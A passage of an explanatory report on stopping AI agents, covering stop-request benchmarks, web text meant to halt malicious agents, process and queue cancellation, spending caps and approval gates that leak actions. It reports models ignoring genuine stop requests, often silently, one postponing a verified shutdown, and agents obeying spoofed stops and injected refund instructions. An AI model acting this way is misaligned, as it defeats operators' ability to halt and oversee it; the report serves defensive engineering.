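|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 47.5% | 11.7% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 29.1% | 3.9% | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 23.0% | 0.0% | 1 |
| Grok 4.6 | 7.3% | 0.4% | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.7% | 8.5% | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0% | 1.1% | 26 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 3.7% | 0.3% | 12 |

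Without verification, the models that most often ignored real stop requests were also the least likely to obey fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always obeyed real requests, but it also obeyed most of the fake ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro came closest to obeying real requests while ignoring fake ones. Perez describes a case outside the laboratory in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

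Verification appears to help a great deal, but the trials do not isolate its effect. The version with signatures also included an explicit "terminate" option and a reminder that the agent could check the request, either of which might have improved compliance. Agents also did not always stop after a signature was confirmed. In recorded sessions of real developers' work, the overall failure rate was only 1.4%, but about 61% of those failures came after the tool had confirmed that the request was genuine. In one benchmark trial, Kimi K3 verified a scheduled shutdown and then postponed it because its fix was "complete and unsubmitted".

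The failure rate again depended on the wording. Without verification, the token-budget notice failed most often, in 31.1% of the command-line trials, while an emergency halt attributed to a human overseer failed in 3.1%. Some models treated the budget notice as a deadline. Kimi K3, for example, wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". In the developer sessions, where verification was available, the plain "Stop now, please" had the highest failure rate, though it is probably the closest of the six wordings to what a worried user would type. Qwen 3.8 27B ignored it 18.2% of the time.

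Most failures were also unannounced. Of the 502 replies that failed to comply in the trials without verification, 385 continued the task without announcing a refusal or delay. A monitor that searches for the words "I refuse" would therefore miss about three quarters of the failures.

These rates cover only a model's first response, plus one more if it used the verification tool, so an agent that ignored one message might have obeyed a second. The trials counted a reply that agreed to terminate as a success but did not test whether any process then ended. Even a model with a perfect score would still need the outside checks described in the previous section.

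### Stopping an agent that belongs to someone else

Text's one advantage over an enforced stop is that it can reach an agent whose harness, processes and keys belong to someone else. For example, a website operator who notices an agent collecting the personal details of everyone listed on the site cannot terminate the agent's processes, but does control the pages it reads. KILLBENCH, a benchmark by Lee and colleagues, measures whether text on those pages can make a malicious agent stop.

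The benchmark contains 550 harmful requests, each worded to get past a model's own refusals. The stopping text appears on the second page an agent visits. Some agents refuse the task before then, so Lee and colleagues exclude those trials from their main measure, the halt rate. An agent counts as a success only if it halts immediately, before taking any harmful action. For example, if 40% of agents refuse before reading the text and 30% halt on reading it, the halt rate is 30/(100 − 40), or 50%.

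They compared four kinds of stopping text and also tested each on agents doing harmless work. Without any stopping text, those agents completed 78.7% of their tasks.

| Text on the page | Malicious agents halted (average) | Harmless tasks still completed (GPT-5.2 only) |
|---|---|---|
| AutoGuard, a text found by automated search | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| A hand-written command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
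| A legal warning citing computer-misuse laws | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| A string of characters optimised to trigger refusals | 3.7% | 48.4% |

Results varied widely around these averages. AutoGuard halted 98.1% of the agents that ran on Grok 4.3 and could view pages as images. It halted 16.4% of agents whose operators had told them to ignore stop signals on web pages, an instruction a determined attacker would presumably give. Across all the texts, agents running on GPT-5.2 halted 46.2% of the time and those on Google's Gemma 4 only 8.9%. In trials on a model whose safety training had been removed, the legal warning halted it 0.16% of the time and AutoGuard 39.5%.

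All these figures are upper bounds on what a real website could expect, because the benchmark guarantees that the agent sees the text, whereas a real agent might skip the page or drop that part of it. To limit the damage to harmless agents, Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only on sensitive pages, such as payment forms and bulk downloads. A method that works about half the time may still be worth having for a site operator with no other control over the agent, but someone who runs the harness has no reason to settle for that success rate.

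### What a cooperative agent can add

An abrupt stop may leave work half-finished, which a compliant agent can avoid because it keeps track of which step it was on. Under the Recuse Signal specification, a halted agent should complete only the minimum needed to leave things in a safe state, report what it has done and return control to its operator. Munirathinam therefore still considers the request useful as a first step, which also leaves a record of which agent was asked to stop and when.

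Agents can also stop without being asked. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, gave 12 models 144 simulated tasks in which the user's instructions omitted something important. One task was to give "Alice Smith" access to a building when it was unclear which Alice Smith the user meant. An agent could quit by explaining its concern and ending the task. Another model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness.

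Telling the agents only that they could quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. Telling them that they must quit if they could not rule out harm, or lacked the information to act safely, raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. Bonagiri and colleagues attribute the difference to a "compulsion to act" that the option to quit does not overcome by itself.

The instructions raised safety by an average of 0.64 for the six proprietary models but by only about 0.15 for the six open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run. Claude 4 Sonnet's score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, and it quit 72% of the tasks. Llama 3.1 8B never quit under the same instructions. Helpfulness fell only slightly on average because small gains among the open-weight models partly offset a drop of about 0.10 among the proprietary ones. Every task was designed to be risky, so the results do not show how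 often such an agent would abandon ordinary work.

Quitting instructions are easy to add and can prevent some emergencies. They do little when an agent detects no problem with what it is doing, which may have been the case with Yue's agent after it lost the instruction to wait. Later corrections may not help either. *When Users Change Their Mind*, a 2026 study, tested six models on web tasks in which users added to, revised or withdrew their requests partway through. It found that even capable agents often continued on outdated assumptions.

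A stop can use the agent's cooperation without depending on it. In the shop's case, a category 1 stop could give the agent ten seconds to finish recording which customers it had already contacted. If the agent ignored the request, the list might be incomplete, but the operating system would still terminate the remaining processes when the ten seconds were up.

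## Stopping the computation and the spending

When an agent ignores a request to stop, the operator has to end the model calls, the programs running on the machine and the work waiting in queues. These parts can restart one another. If the operator only breaks off a model call, for instance, the harness may take this for a network fault and try again. Working in the following order avoids most such restarts:

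1. **Refuse new model calls.** Mark the run as stopped in a place the agent cannot write to, and make every model call check that mark first.
2. **Cancel generation at the provider.** End the calls in progress by closing the connection or sending a cancel command, depending on which of these the provider acts on.
3. **Signal the harness.** Tell the loop to end, so that it can save its state and hand out no more work.
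4. **End the process group.** Ask shell commands and their children to exit, wait a few seconds, then kill whatever remains.
5. **Reach the subagents.** Repeat these steps for every agent the first one started, including those on other machines.
6. **Clear queues and retries.** Remove the run's waiting jobs.
7. **Prevent automatic restart.** Make sure that no supervisor, schedule or saved checkpoint revives the run.

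The operator can block the tools and revoke the keys at the same time, which a later section covers.

Hemingway (2026), in *Four experiments in AI agent kill switches*, tried the first step on a simulated agent that never stops on its own. The program checked a stop flag before each paid call and also stopped after 50 steps. Someone has to set the flag, but the step limit works even if nobody notices a problem. Hemingway kept the flag in an environment variable and recommends a shared database such as Redis for real use. That change is essential because nobody can change a running program's environment variables from outside. The demonstration also lets the agent continue if the flag is missing. For an emergency stop, a missing or unreachable flag should block the call, although a database outage would then halt every agent that depends on it.

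### Stopping at once or at a safe point

A check before each call cannot interrupt a call already under way, so the operator also has to decide what happens to work in progress. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes three choices in Eino, an open-source framework for building agents in the Go programming language.

| When the agent stops | What it leaves half done | When this suits |
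|---|---|---|
| At once | A partial reply, and possibly a tool that has acted without the harness recording the result | The call in progress is itself doing the harm |
| After the current model call | Tool requests that the model has written but the harness has not carried out | The operator needs the complete reply and no tool is running |
| After the current tool calls | The rest of the task, though every action already begun is complete | A half-finished action would do more harm than a finished one |

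The third choice is the tidiest, but it would have been the worst one for the shop owner. Her mailing script was a single tool call, so waiting for it to finish would have meant letting all 400 emails go out. Waiting is better when a transfer has taken money from one account and not yet paid it into another.

A developer can combine the second and third choices, so that the agent stops at whichever point comes first. But an agent stuck in a long tool call may never reach a safe point, so CloudWeGo advises always setting a time limit, after which Eino stops the agent at once. The cancel function reports one of three outcomes: the cancellation worked, it timed out and Eino escalated to an immediate stop, or the agent had already finished. An interface should tell the user which outcome occurred, since in the last case all of the agent's actions have taken place.

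Eino's defaults suit ordinary use better than emergencies. Calling the plain stop function on a continuously running agent lets the current turn finish. Cancelling a single run stops only the main agent unless the developer chooses to include subagents, and CloudWeGo advises of that option, "When in doubt, don't add it." For an emergency stop, the sensible default is to include them. Eino's immediate stop for a running service does reach nested agents, and an operator can try a graceful stop first, then an immediate one a few seconds later.

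### Ending the whole process group

All of this depends on whether the running code can be stopped. Cancellation can be cooperative, where the code ends itself on request, or forced, where the operating system ends it. An operating system can kill a process safely enough because each process has its own memory. Threads, which run separate tasks inside a process, share memory, so killing one could leave the others with half-written data or a lock that is never released.

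ConnectOnion's *Stop Is a Process-Tree Operation* describes what happens when a harness relies on threads. ConnectOnion, a framework for building agents, ran each tool on a thread that it could abandon. An operator approved a shell command that waits for 120 seconds, then pressed Stop. The browser promptly showed the tool as interrupted, but the shell and the waiting command were both still running on the machine. ConnectOnion had ignored the thread's later output and carried on, which protected the conversation but did not stop the command, so this reference classes it as concealment.

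The commands a shell starts can keep running after the shell is killed, so ConnectOnion now starts each shell in a new session. This puts the shell and its children in a group that the operating system can signal together. The tool regularly checks for a stop request. When one arrives, or when the command reaches its time limit, the tool sends the group SIGTERM, a termination request that gives programs a chance to clean up. After a short grace period, it kills any remaining processes with SIGKILL, which programs cannot catch or ignore.

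A grace period of a few seconds may give a database the time it needs to finish a write, but it also lets a mailing script send more email. Stopping the process group misses child processes that have started their own session, as background services commonly do. Running the agent's commands in a container and then shutting down the container stops those too. Neither method stops a job that a command has already started on another computer.

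ConnectOnion's test for the repair starts a real child process, records its identifier, presses Stop and confirms that the process no longer exists. The repair covers only hosted runs, and direct local calls keep the old behaviour, so buyers need to test the mode their business will use.

### Late effects in six frameworks

In Khan's six frameworks, whether a tool could still act after a cancellation or timeout depended largely on how the developer wrote it. A blocking tool holds its thread until it finishes, so frameworks usually run it on a separate worker thread. An asynchronous tool hands back control whenever it has to wait, such as for a web reply, and in Python the scheduler can cancel it then.

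| Framework | Cancelled, tool on a worker thread | Cancelled, asynchronous tool | Deadline passes during a tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Tool acted afterwards | Stopped | Tool acted after the reported timeout |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Tool acted afterwards | No result | Stopped |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Tool acted afterwards | Stopped | Tool acted after the reported timeout |
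| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tool acted afterwards | Stopped | Asynchronous tools stopped; the framework refuses a time limit on a blocking tool |
| CrewAI | Tool acted afterwards | No result | Tool acted, and only then did the caller see the timeout |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Does not apply | Tool acted afterwards | Tool acted after the reported timeout |

Tools on worker threads still acted after cancellation in all five Python frameworks. LlamaIndex, for example, has its own cancel command, which raises an error inside the workflow but does not reach the worker thread. Asynchronous tools stopped in all three Python frameworks where Khan tested them. They did not stop in LangGraph.js, which runs on Node, because JavaScript cannot interrupt a promise, its form of asynchronous work, once that work has begun. The tool's action took effect after the framework had acknowledged the abort.

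LangGraph and the Microsoft framework had no built-in time limit for a run in the versions tested, so Khan imposed one with the programming language's ordinary tools. Their timeout failures therefore show what happens when a developer does the same, rather than a fault in a built-in feature. CrewAI is the framework mentioned earlier that passed the strict test because it reported the timeout late.

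The OpenAI kit takes the most careful approach. If a developer tries to attach its time limit to a blocking tool, the kit reports an error before any agent runs. This is inconvenient, but it prevents someone from relying on a limit that would not work.

Khan ranks late effects after a cancellation or timeout as less serious than effects that occur while a person is still deciding on an approval, partly because each involves only one action already under way. That ranking is reasonable for a tool that makes a single payment, but it understates the danger of a tool like the mailing script, where one call can have hundreds of effects. The probes show that late effects can occur but don't measure how often they do in real use. To guard against them, a developer who has to use blocking code can run it in a separate process, which the operating system can kill.

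Khan ran the same test on Temporal, an engine for durable execution. Developers often use such engines for reliability because they record each completed step, so a run can survive a crash. A Temporal tool can send heartbeats, which are regular messages confirming that it is still working. Cancellations have no other documented way to reach the tool. A blocking tool that sent heartbeats received the cancellation and did nothing further. An identical tool without heartbeats carried out its effect after the caller had received notice of the cancellation. Tools that overran their deadline also acted late, and Temporal's log recorded one finishing after it had timed out.

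Temporal documents this behaviour, so Khan does not treat it as a mismatch between documented and actual behaviour. A stop therefore requires heartbeats from every long-running tool. The interval also matters, because a tool that sends a heartbeat once a minute can run for up to a minute before it receives the signal to stop.

### Cancelling work on another company's servers

Operators cannot kill processes on someone else's computer, so they depend on whatever cancel command the other side offers. The Model Context Protocol treats a closed web connection as a cancellation of an ordinary request, but this does not apply to long jobs run under its *Tasks* extension. If the client supports the extension, the server alone decides whether to answer a tool call with a task number and continue the work in the background. To stop the job, the client has to send a separate cancel command with that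 number.

The extension requires the server only to acknowledge the command, and the server "is not obligated to actually stop the work". After the acknowledgement, the task may still show as working, and it may end as completed. The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it has sent the command, but in an emergency it should keep them, because the protocol provides no list of tasks and a client that has lost the task's number cannot find out how the task ended. The harness should write every task number to disk when it receives it, which the extension also recommends as protection against crashes.

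Since the July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (2026), any copy of a server can handle any request. A cancel command therefore has to include the task number in its header to reach the copy that holds the task.

The Model Context Protocol also recommends setting a time limit on every request and cancelling the request if no answer arrives in time. A client may restart the clock whenever the tool reports progress, but it should also enforce a fixed maximum. Otherwise, a tool stuck in a loop could run indefinitely as long as it kept reporting progress.

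Agent2Agent, or A2A, is a protocol for delegating work from one agent to another, often at a different company. According to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026), the client can see the other agent's public description and the state of each task, but not its tools, memory or plan. A2A's cancel command asks the other agent to try to stop the task, but the specification doesn't guarantee success. Closing the connection doesn't stop the task. By default, the call that starts a task returns only when the task has finished or needs input, and the client may not learn the task's ID until then. A client that might need to cancel should therefore ask for an immediate reply. Otherwise it would have to search for the task in the list A2A provides.

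A company that implements A2A can promise even less. Google Cloud's *Method*, the reference page for its cancel command, states that the client "should expect no more task updates" after cancelling. That promise covers messages about the work, but the work itself might continue.

Cancelling an OpenAI background job twice is harmless, because the second call returns the final record of the job. An emergency button can therefore repeat the cancel command until it receives a response, in case the first attempt was lost.

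A cancel command can always arrive just after the work has finished. The systems handle this differently:

| Kind of work | Does closing the connection cancel it? | What the client learns if the work finished first |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Model Context Protocol request over the web | Yes, though the server may be unable to stop | Usually nothing, because the client should ignore a late response |
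| Model Context Protocol task | No | The task shows as completed, with its result |
| A2A task | No | An error saying that the task cannot be cancelled |
| OpenAI background job | No | The job's final status, if the application asks for it |

The A2A error often means that the task is complete and its effects have happened, though it looks like a failed stop. When the harness receives this error, it should fetch the task's final state and show it to the user. It should also save the response to its first cancel command, because a repeated command may return "not found". That error can mean either that the other agent has already cancelled and deleted the task or that the task number was wrong.

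### Queues, retries and automatic restarts

Much of the software around an agent exists to keep it going. Restate's *A remote control for your agents* (2026) gives the example of a team that removes a web service without telling anyone, leaving hundreds of agents endlessly retrying a tool that depends on it. The problem is familiar, though Restate has an interest in the example because it sells a durable-execution engine. The engine is designed to recover interrupted runs and complete them, so killing the agents' processes would achieve little. The operator has to stop the runs through the engine. Each run in Restate has an identifier that stays valid through crashes and software updates, and the operator can use it to cancel the run wherever it is executing.

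A cancelled Restate run receives an exception, an error signal that the developer's code can catch to clean up. Any steps the developer has written to undo earlier work then run. These steps can be useful, but they have new effects. One might issue refunds or send apologies while the operator believes everything has stopped. Whoever designs the stop should decide beforehand which steps may run in an emergency and which need a person's approval first.

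Restate can also pause runs, which then resume where they left off. This works well for planned database maintenance. After an emergency, however, resuming a run would continue the task that caused the trouble, so the operator should cancel the run or make sure nobody resumes the whole batch without reviewing it.

Saved checkpoints carry a similar risk. If a developer has given Eino a place to store them, an agent stopped partway through a task automatically resumes it the next time it starts under the same identifier. The developer can tell Eino not to save a checkpoint when stopping, but that also discards the record of the agent's progress. An investigator might want that record, so it may be better to keep a copy under an identifier that no restart uses.

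Servers also commonly run a supervisor, a program that restarts any process that dies. The operator has to disable the supervisor before killing the harness, or the harness may be running again within seconds. As a second defence, the harness can check at startup for the mark from the first step, which shows that the run has ended, so that a restarted copy does not make another model call.

### Spending limits

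If a spending limit acts quickly enough, it can stop a run that nobody is watching. For example, a run with 40 subagents that each cost $0.30 a minute costs $12 a minute.

The tightest control is a spending cap that the harness, or a gateway in front of the model provider, enforces before each call. The harness or gateway calculates the most the next call could cost and refuses the call if that exceeds the remaining budget. When many subagents share a budget, it also has to reserve that amount before the call starts. Suppose $1.00 is left and each call can cost up to $0.10. If 40 subagents check the balance at the same moment, all of them can go ahead and together spend up to $4.00. If each call reserves its $0.10 first, only ten go ahead. Any unused money can return to the budget when a call ends. The cap covers only spending that passes through the harness or gateway, so a cloud machine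 that the agent has rented would keep costing money.

A cap at the provider covers every program that uses the account, including one that bypasses the harness, but it reacts more slowly. According to Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, monthly caps for projects that use its Gemini models take effect after a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for anything spent in the meantime. At $12 a minute, the delay could add $120 to the bill for the 40 subagents. Google Cloud suggests setting its similar caps slightly below the real limit for this reason. If the delay is the same, the cap for the subagents should be at least $120 below the limit.

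These caps use estimated costs, before any discounts. Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* explains that they therefore trigger well before actual costs appear in billing reports. Google Cloud also sends notices at 50%, 80% and 100% of the budget, but a notice does not stop anything by itself, and the recipient may not see it in time.

Bills are also weak evidence that a stop has worked. PPC Land's *Google finally adds Gemini API spend caps after billing chaos hit devs* mentions a developer who reported that charges grew by $200 in 20 minutes after every API key was deleted. Work that was still running and late charges for earlier work would look the same on the bill. Only the provider's usage records, showing the time of each call, could distinguish them.

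Some limits also reset automatically. According to Google Cloud's *Configure pay-as-you-go usage above quota*, usage stopped by a monthly limit resumes at the start of the next month. A looping agent that hits this limit on the 28th could start spending again on the 1st if nobody has ended its run.

### The cost of each delay

The cost of a late stop is the rate of spending multiplied by the total delay. That delay is the sum of the time it takes to detect the problem, the time the stop order takes to reach every subagent, and the time the subagents take to drain, meaning to finish what they are doing. If detection takes 5 minutes, propagation 0.5 and draining 2, the 40 subagents cost 40 × $0.30 × (5 + 0.5 + 2) = $90 after the trouble begins.

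| Delay | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the problem | 5 | $60 |
| Propagating the order | 0.5 | $6 |
| Draining current work | 2 | $24 |
| Total | 7.5 | $90 |

Detection is the delay most worth cutting. Reducing it to one minute saves $48, whereas delivering the stop order to every subagent instantly would save only $6. Killing the subagents without letting them drain would save at most $24, and probably less, because draining costs only $12 if they finish at an even pace over the two minutes and so run for one minute on average. Once detection takes less than two minutes, draining becomes the largest expense, and a shorter grace period becomes worth its risks.

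An alarm on total spending may not detect a loop quickly, because a looping agent can cost the same per minute as a working one. Hemingway retells a second-hand account of four research agents, two of which passed messages back and forth for eleven days. Every health check passed, and nobody noticed until a $47,000 invoice arrived. That is about $3 a minute on average, a quarter of the rate in the example. At that rate, detection within an hour would have kept the cost to about $180, and a provider's cap with a ten-minute delay would have been exceeded by only about $30. A limit on the number of steps, or an alarm for repeated messages, would probably have caught the loop sooner than a spending alarm or cap.

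The same calculation applies to the agents' actions. If each of the 40 subagents sends one email a minute, they send 300 emails during the 7.5 minutes, including 100 after someone orders a stop. Those 100 emails may matter far more than the $30 spent on computing in the last 2.5 minutes, and payments may matter even more.

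## Keeping actions from happening while a person decides

Stopping a whole run is drastic when only one action looks risky, so most agent frameworks offer an approval gate, which makes a chosen action wait until a person approves or rejects it. OpenAI says of its version that "the run pauses until you approve or reject it." But sometimes only part of the run pauses, and a refund can go through before an employee rejects it.

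### How an approval gate suspends and resumes a run

A person may take seconds or days to answer, so the harness saves the run and resumes it later. In LangGraph, the developer calls "interrupt" where a person should decide. LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, explains that the call raises an exception, which the framework catches. The framework then saves the state of the run and passes the question to the program that started it. When the answer arrives, that program starts the run again under the same identifier and passes the answer in.

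Other frameworks work similarly. The example in OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* writes the paused run to a file and loads it later, possibly in a different process. An approval there covers one tool call unless the reviewer chooses to approve all future calls to that tool. In the Microsoft framework, a run that needs approval ends with a request for input, and the caller answers in a new run.

*Agent interrupts*, from the AI application framework Genkit, describes two ways to answer an interrupt. "Respond" supplies the tool's result directly, so the tool does not run again, while "restart" runs the tool again with its original input. Genkit checks each answer against the session's history and refuses a restart if the input has changed. Without that check, someone could get approval for a £20 refund and resume the run with one for £2,000.

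### A refund beside a lookup

Models can request several tools in one reply, and frameworks often run them in parallel to save time. Suppose a customer asks for £200 back, and the shop wants an employee to approve every refund. The model requests two tools at once, one to look up the order and one to issue the refund. The developer has put the approval request in the lookup branch, so that the employee can see the order before deciding, and assumes that a pause there will hold everything else. The following then happens:

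1. The lookup branch fetches the order, asks for approval and suspends itself.
2. The refund branch, which started at the same time, sends the refund to the payment company.
3. The step ends, and the framework saves the state and returns control to the shop's program.
4. The employee sees the question and clicks "reject".
5. The framework records the rejection, but the customer already has the money.

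Khan calls this a sibling leak, because the gate suspends its own branch while a sibling branch in the same step keeps running. The employee could not have prevented the refund by reacting faster, since she was asked only after the step had ended. Khan tested this on LangGraph with five pause lengths from zero to two seconds, running 20 trials at each. The action went through during the pause in all 100 trials.

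If the approval request were inside the refund tool, the refund would wait and only the harmless lookup would go ahead. But the same turn might also include an email telling the customer that the refund is on its way. If the email tool doesn't require approval too, the email goes out while the employee is still deciding. Developers therefore have to consider which actions can run while another waits for approval, as well as which actions need approval.

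### Results from six frameworks

The results in this table come from Khan's probes, so they show how the frameworks behave without a language model. They apply to the versions available around July 2026.

| Framework | What can run in parallel | Did a sibling act during the pause? | Did work done before the pause run twice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Branches of one step | Yes | Yes |
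| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Branches of one step | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Steps that react to events | Yes | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Components that receive messages at the same time | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Tool calls from one model turn | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Not applicable | No gate before execution | Not tested |

All five implementations with a gate before execution let an action through before the person had decided. Rejections in these five came too late as a result of the same fault. The five represent four independent designs, since LangGraph.js is a port of LangGraph. The CrewAI feature that Khan examined has no such gate because it collects feedback after a tool has run.

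Each of the 1,000 random LangGraph workflows mentioned earlier had three to eight steps, one approval gate in a random position and one to three actions. An action went through during the pause only if it ran in parallel with the gate in the same step. None of the 363 actions that came after the gate on its own branch went through early. A LangGraph developer can therefore keep risky actions from going through early by placing them all after the gate. This is harder when a model decides at run time which tools to request together.

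Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has only three options. It can make every action in the step wait for the decision, which gives up the time saved by running them in parallel. It can let some of them through, or it can pass each action through a separate check that accounts for the pending decision. Khan's repair uses the third option and is covered in the next section, with the controls at the tool boundary.

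If everything freezes while a person decides, a single unanswered question could block the whole session. In the design described in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), an agent that needs approval for one action receives a reference number and can carry on with other tasks. A reasonable compromise would let reads continue while every write waits. Joshi (2026), in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, proposes a similar split for the period when a model is still writing its reply. Tools that only read may start early, but writes and anything that needs approval have to wait.

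### How often models trigger the leak

The leak can happen only when a model requests a risky action and something else in the same turn. Khan used ten invented tasks, such as looking something up and then making a transfer, to measure how often models do this. The prompts did not mention running anything in parallel. Khan then connected four models to a real LangGraph program and ran the three tasks most likely to cause the problem, 100 times each.

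| Model | Risky action requested beside a harmless one, ten tasks | Action took place during the pause, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 (44%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 (19%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 (9%) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek (a different version in each test) | 0% | 0 of 300 |

In total, 215 of 1,200 runs leaked. Whenever a model requested the actions together, the risky one went through. This was almost bound to happen, because Khan's program put the approval request and the risky action on separate branches, as in the refund example. The percentages therefore measure how often the models requested the actions together, and they add little about LangGraph to what the tests without a model had already shown. GPT-4o behaved similarly when Khan connected it to LlamaIndex, where 121 of 300 runs leaked, and to LangGraph.js,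 where 143 did.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. GPT-4o combined the actions in 75% of runs on a cleanup task and never on a transfer task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 34% of runs on the transfer task and never on the cleanup task. A developer who tested either model on only one task could easily conclude it was safe.

The results also depended on the connection to the model. Llama almost never combined the actions through OpenRouter, but through another provider it did so in 90% of the cleanup runs that reached the risky tool. Khan removed the risky tool to test whether caution explained the low rate. Llama still made only one request at a time through OpenRouter, so the low rate probably had more to do with the connection than with the model.

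The risk looks lower in everyday work. Khan also ran GPT-4o and Claude on tau-bench, an independent benchmark that simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The models mostly gathered information in parallel and then made changes one at a time. In the 71 turns that included an action needing approval, neither model combined that action with a harmless read. GPT-4o requested two or more changes together in nine of its 52 turns of this kind, and Claude never did. Khan calls the everyday risk latent because the frameworks allow the failure but the models usually act in ways that avoid it.

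Those habits depend on the task. Khan selected five jobs that each needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team. GPT-4o requested both actions in the same turn in all 500 runs. Because of that selection, the result doesn't show how often this happens in everyday use, but such jobs are common enough to matter. In tau-bench's reference solutions, 45 of 115 shop tasks and 15 of 50 airline tasks require at least two changes.

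An attacker can also produce the combination on purpose. Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a customer's support ticket and ran each of four models 100 times. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in seven and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. All 121 refunds went through while the approval request was still open. A low rate in ordinary use therefore does little to show that an agent is safe if it reads messages from strangers.

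Most of these figures come from old models. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, both from 2024, account for 189 of the 215 leaks, and all 500 runs used GPT-4o. More recently, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, gave GPT-6.1-Sol, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 a set of shop tasks in which a person approved or rejected an action. No software blocked the rejected actions, yet the models carried out none of them in 300 trials. This shows that the models respected a decision once they had it, but not how often they request two actions before anyone has decided.

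### Double execution after a resume

A gate can also cause an action to happen twice, as in the earlier example where a card was charged again after an approval. Some frameworks, including LangGraph, restart a paused step from the beginning. The restart occurred in all 1,000 of Khan's random workflows, and LangChain documents it as intended behaviour.

The repetitions can add up. Suppose a step emails the manager, asks for a decision, and does both again if the answer is invalid. By the time the third question appears, the manager has received six emails instead of three, because the first resume repeats one email and the second repeats two.

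LangChain therefore advises developers to put actions after the approval request or in a separate step. Any action that has to come before the request should be idempotent, meaning that repeating it changes nothing further. For example, marking an order as "refunded" a second time has no effect, whereas repeating a £200 payment sends another £200. In the forum thread *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a developer complains that splitting each step in two "feels like ceremony forced by the runtime". CloudWeGo's *Eino* manual describes the same kind of restart as LangGraph's.

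The other three frameworks with a gate avoided double execution in Khan's tests. OpenAI's and Microsoft's save the results of completed work with the paused run, and LlamaIndex restores the record of which steps have finished. But saved progress helps only if it survives a crash. Khan found that, in one setting, LangGraph saves a finished step's results and the next checkpoint in no fixed order. After a crash at the same point, one machine repeated the action and another did not. Several other developers reproduced the problem.

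The log of tool calls recommended earlier for the stop screen also helps here. Joshi adds that if the harness crashes before a result arrives, the model should be told on restart that the outcome is unknown and that it needs to check before repeating the action.

Temporal, the durable-execution engine from the previous section, is designed to prevent double execution. Khan shut down its worker during an approval pause and made a new one replay the entire history, and the earlier action still happened only once. But a sibling action went through while the workflow was waiting for a decision, as in the agent frameworks. Khan does not count this against Temporal, because it does not promise that waiting in one branch will hold up the others. A team that moves to such an engine to fix its approvals would stop issuing refunds twice, but would still have the problem of refunds going out before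 a person decides.

### Answers that go missing or out of date

Even when an action waits properly for a person's answer, the answer may not have the intended effect. Deng and colleagues examined public workflows for n8n, a tool for connecting applications and AI models into automatic processes. Of the 59 workflows where they could compare the effects of approving and rejecting, four carried out the action after a rejection. Three of them never checked which answer the person had given, and one of these published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch correctly but then recorded the status as "Approved". The workflows' builders made these mistakes, and testing the "reject" button once would have exposed each of them.

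Approvals can also get lost. In Google's Agent Development Kit, Deng and colleagues had agents propose two order cancellations at once and approved both in one reply. In all three tasks and with all three models, only one of the two cancellations took place. When the two requests were answered separately, both cancellations went through every time. In CrewAI 1.15.37, which can attach a request for feedback to a step of a workflow, half of 672 approved actions never happened after the run resumed, though none of the 672 rejected actions happened either. The trials concentrated on situations likely to cause trouble, so the rate in normal use may be much lower. A lost approval is usually safer than an ignored rejection, but not when the approved action is itself a cancellation.

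An approval may also be out of date by the time the action runs. Deng and colleagues tested this with Agno, another agent framework. A person approved a bank transfer on the condition that a certain reserve stayed in the account, but another payment then used up the money. The transfer still went ahead in all four trials with each of the three models. When a person instead withdrew an approved transfer and asked for a different one, the framework could carry out the old transfer before it processed the new message. LangChain advises checking prices, stock and policies again after a long pause. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) go further in *Guarded Commits* by checking the recorded approval immediately before the action takes place.

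### Thirteen public incidents

Khan searched the public issue trackers of all six frameworks to see whether these failures occur outside the laboratory. Thirteen reports by other people, the earliest from March 2025, describe a direct failure of a stop or an approval. Six are about work that ran again after a resume, five about approvals in parallel branches, and two about cancellations that did not stop the work.

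The five reports about parallel branches describe LangGraph mixing up approval requests that were open at once, which points to the same missing safeguard. But none of the people who filed them reported that an action had gone through while they were deciding, so the reports are weaker evidence than they first appear. Experiments provide solid evidence of the sibling leak, but no public report confirms that it has affected anyone. Khan suggests that operators may not notice such a leak or may blame the tool, which is plausible but can't be checked from the reports.

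The count also does not measure how common the failures are, because it depends on how many people use each framework and how many of them file reports. LangGraph has the largest tracker. Khan treats the thirteen as a minimum.

### What has changed since July 2026

Khan tested LangGraph 1.2.7, but LangChain's current manual covers features that need version 1.2.12. According to the manual, the step still restarts from the beginning. The manual explains how to answer several parallel requests at once but gives no rule for other actions in the same step. Developers should assume the sibling leak remains until a test shows otherwise.

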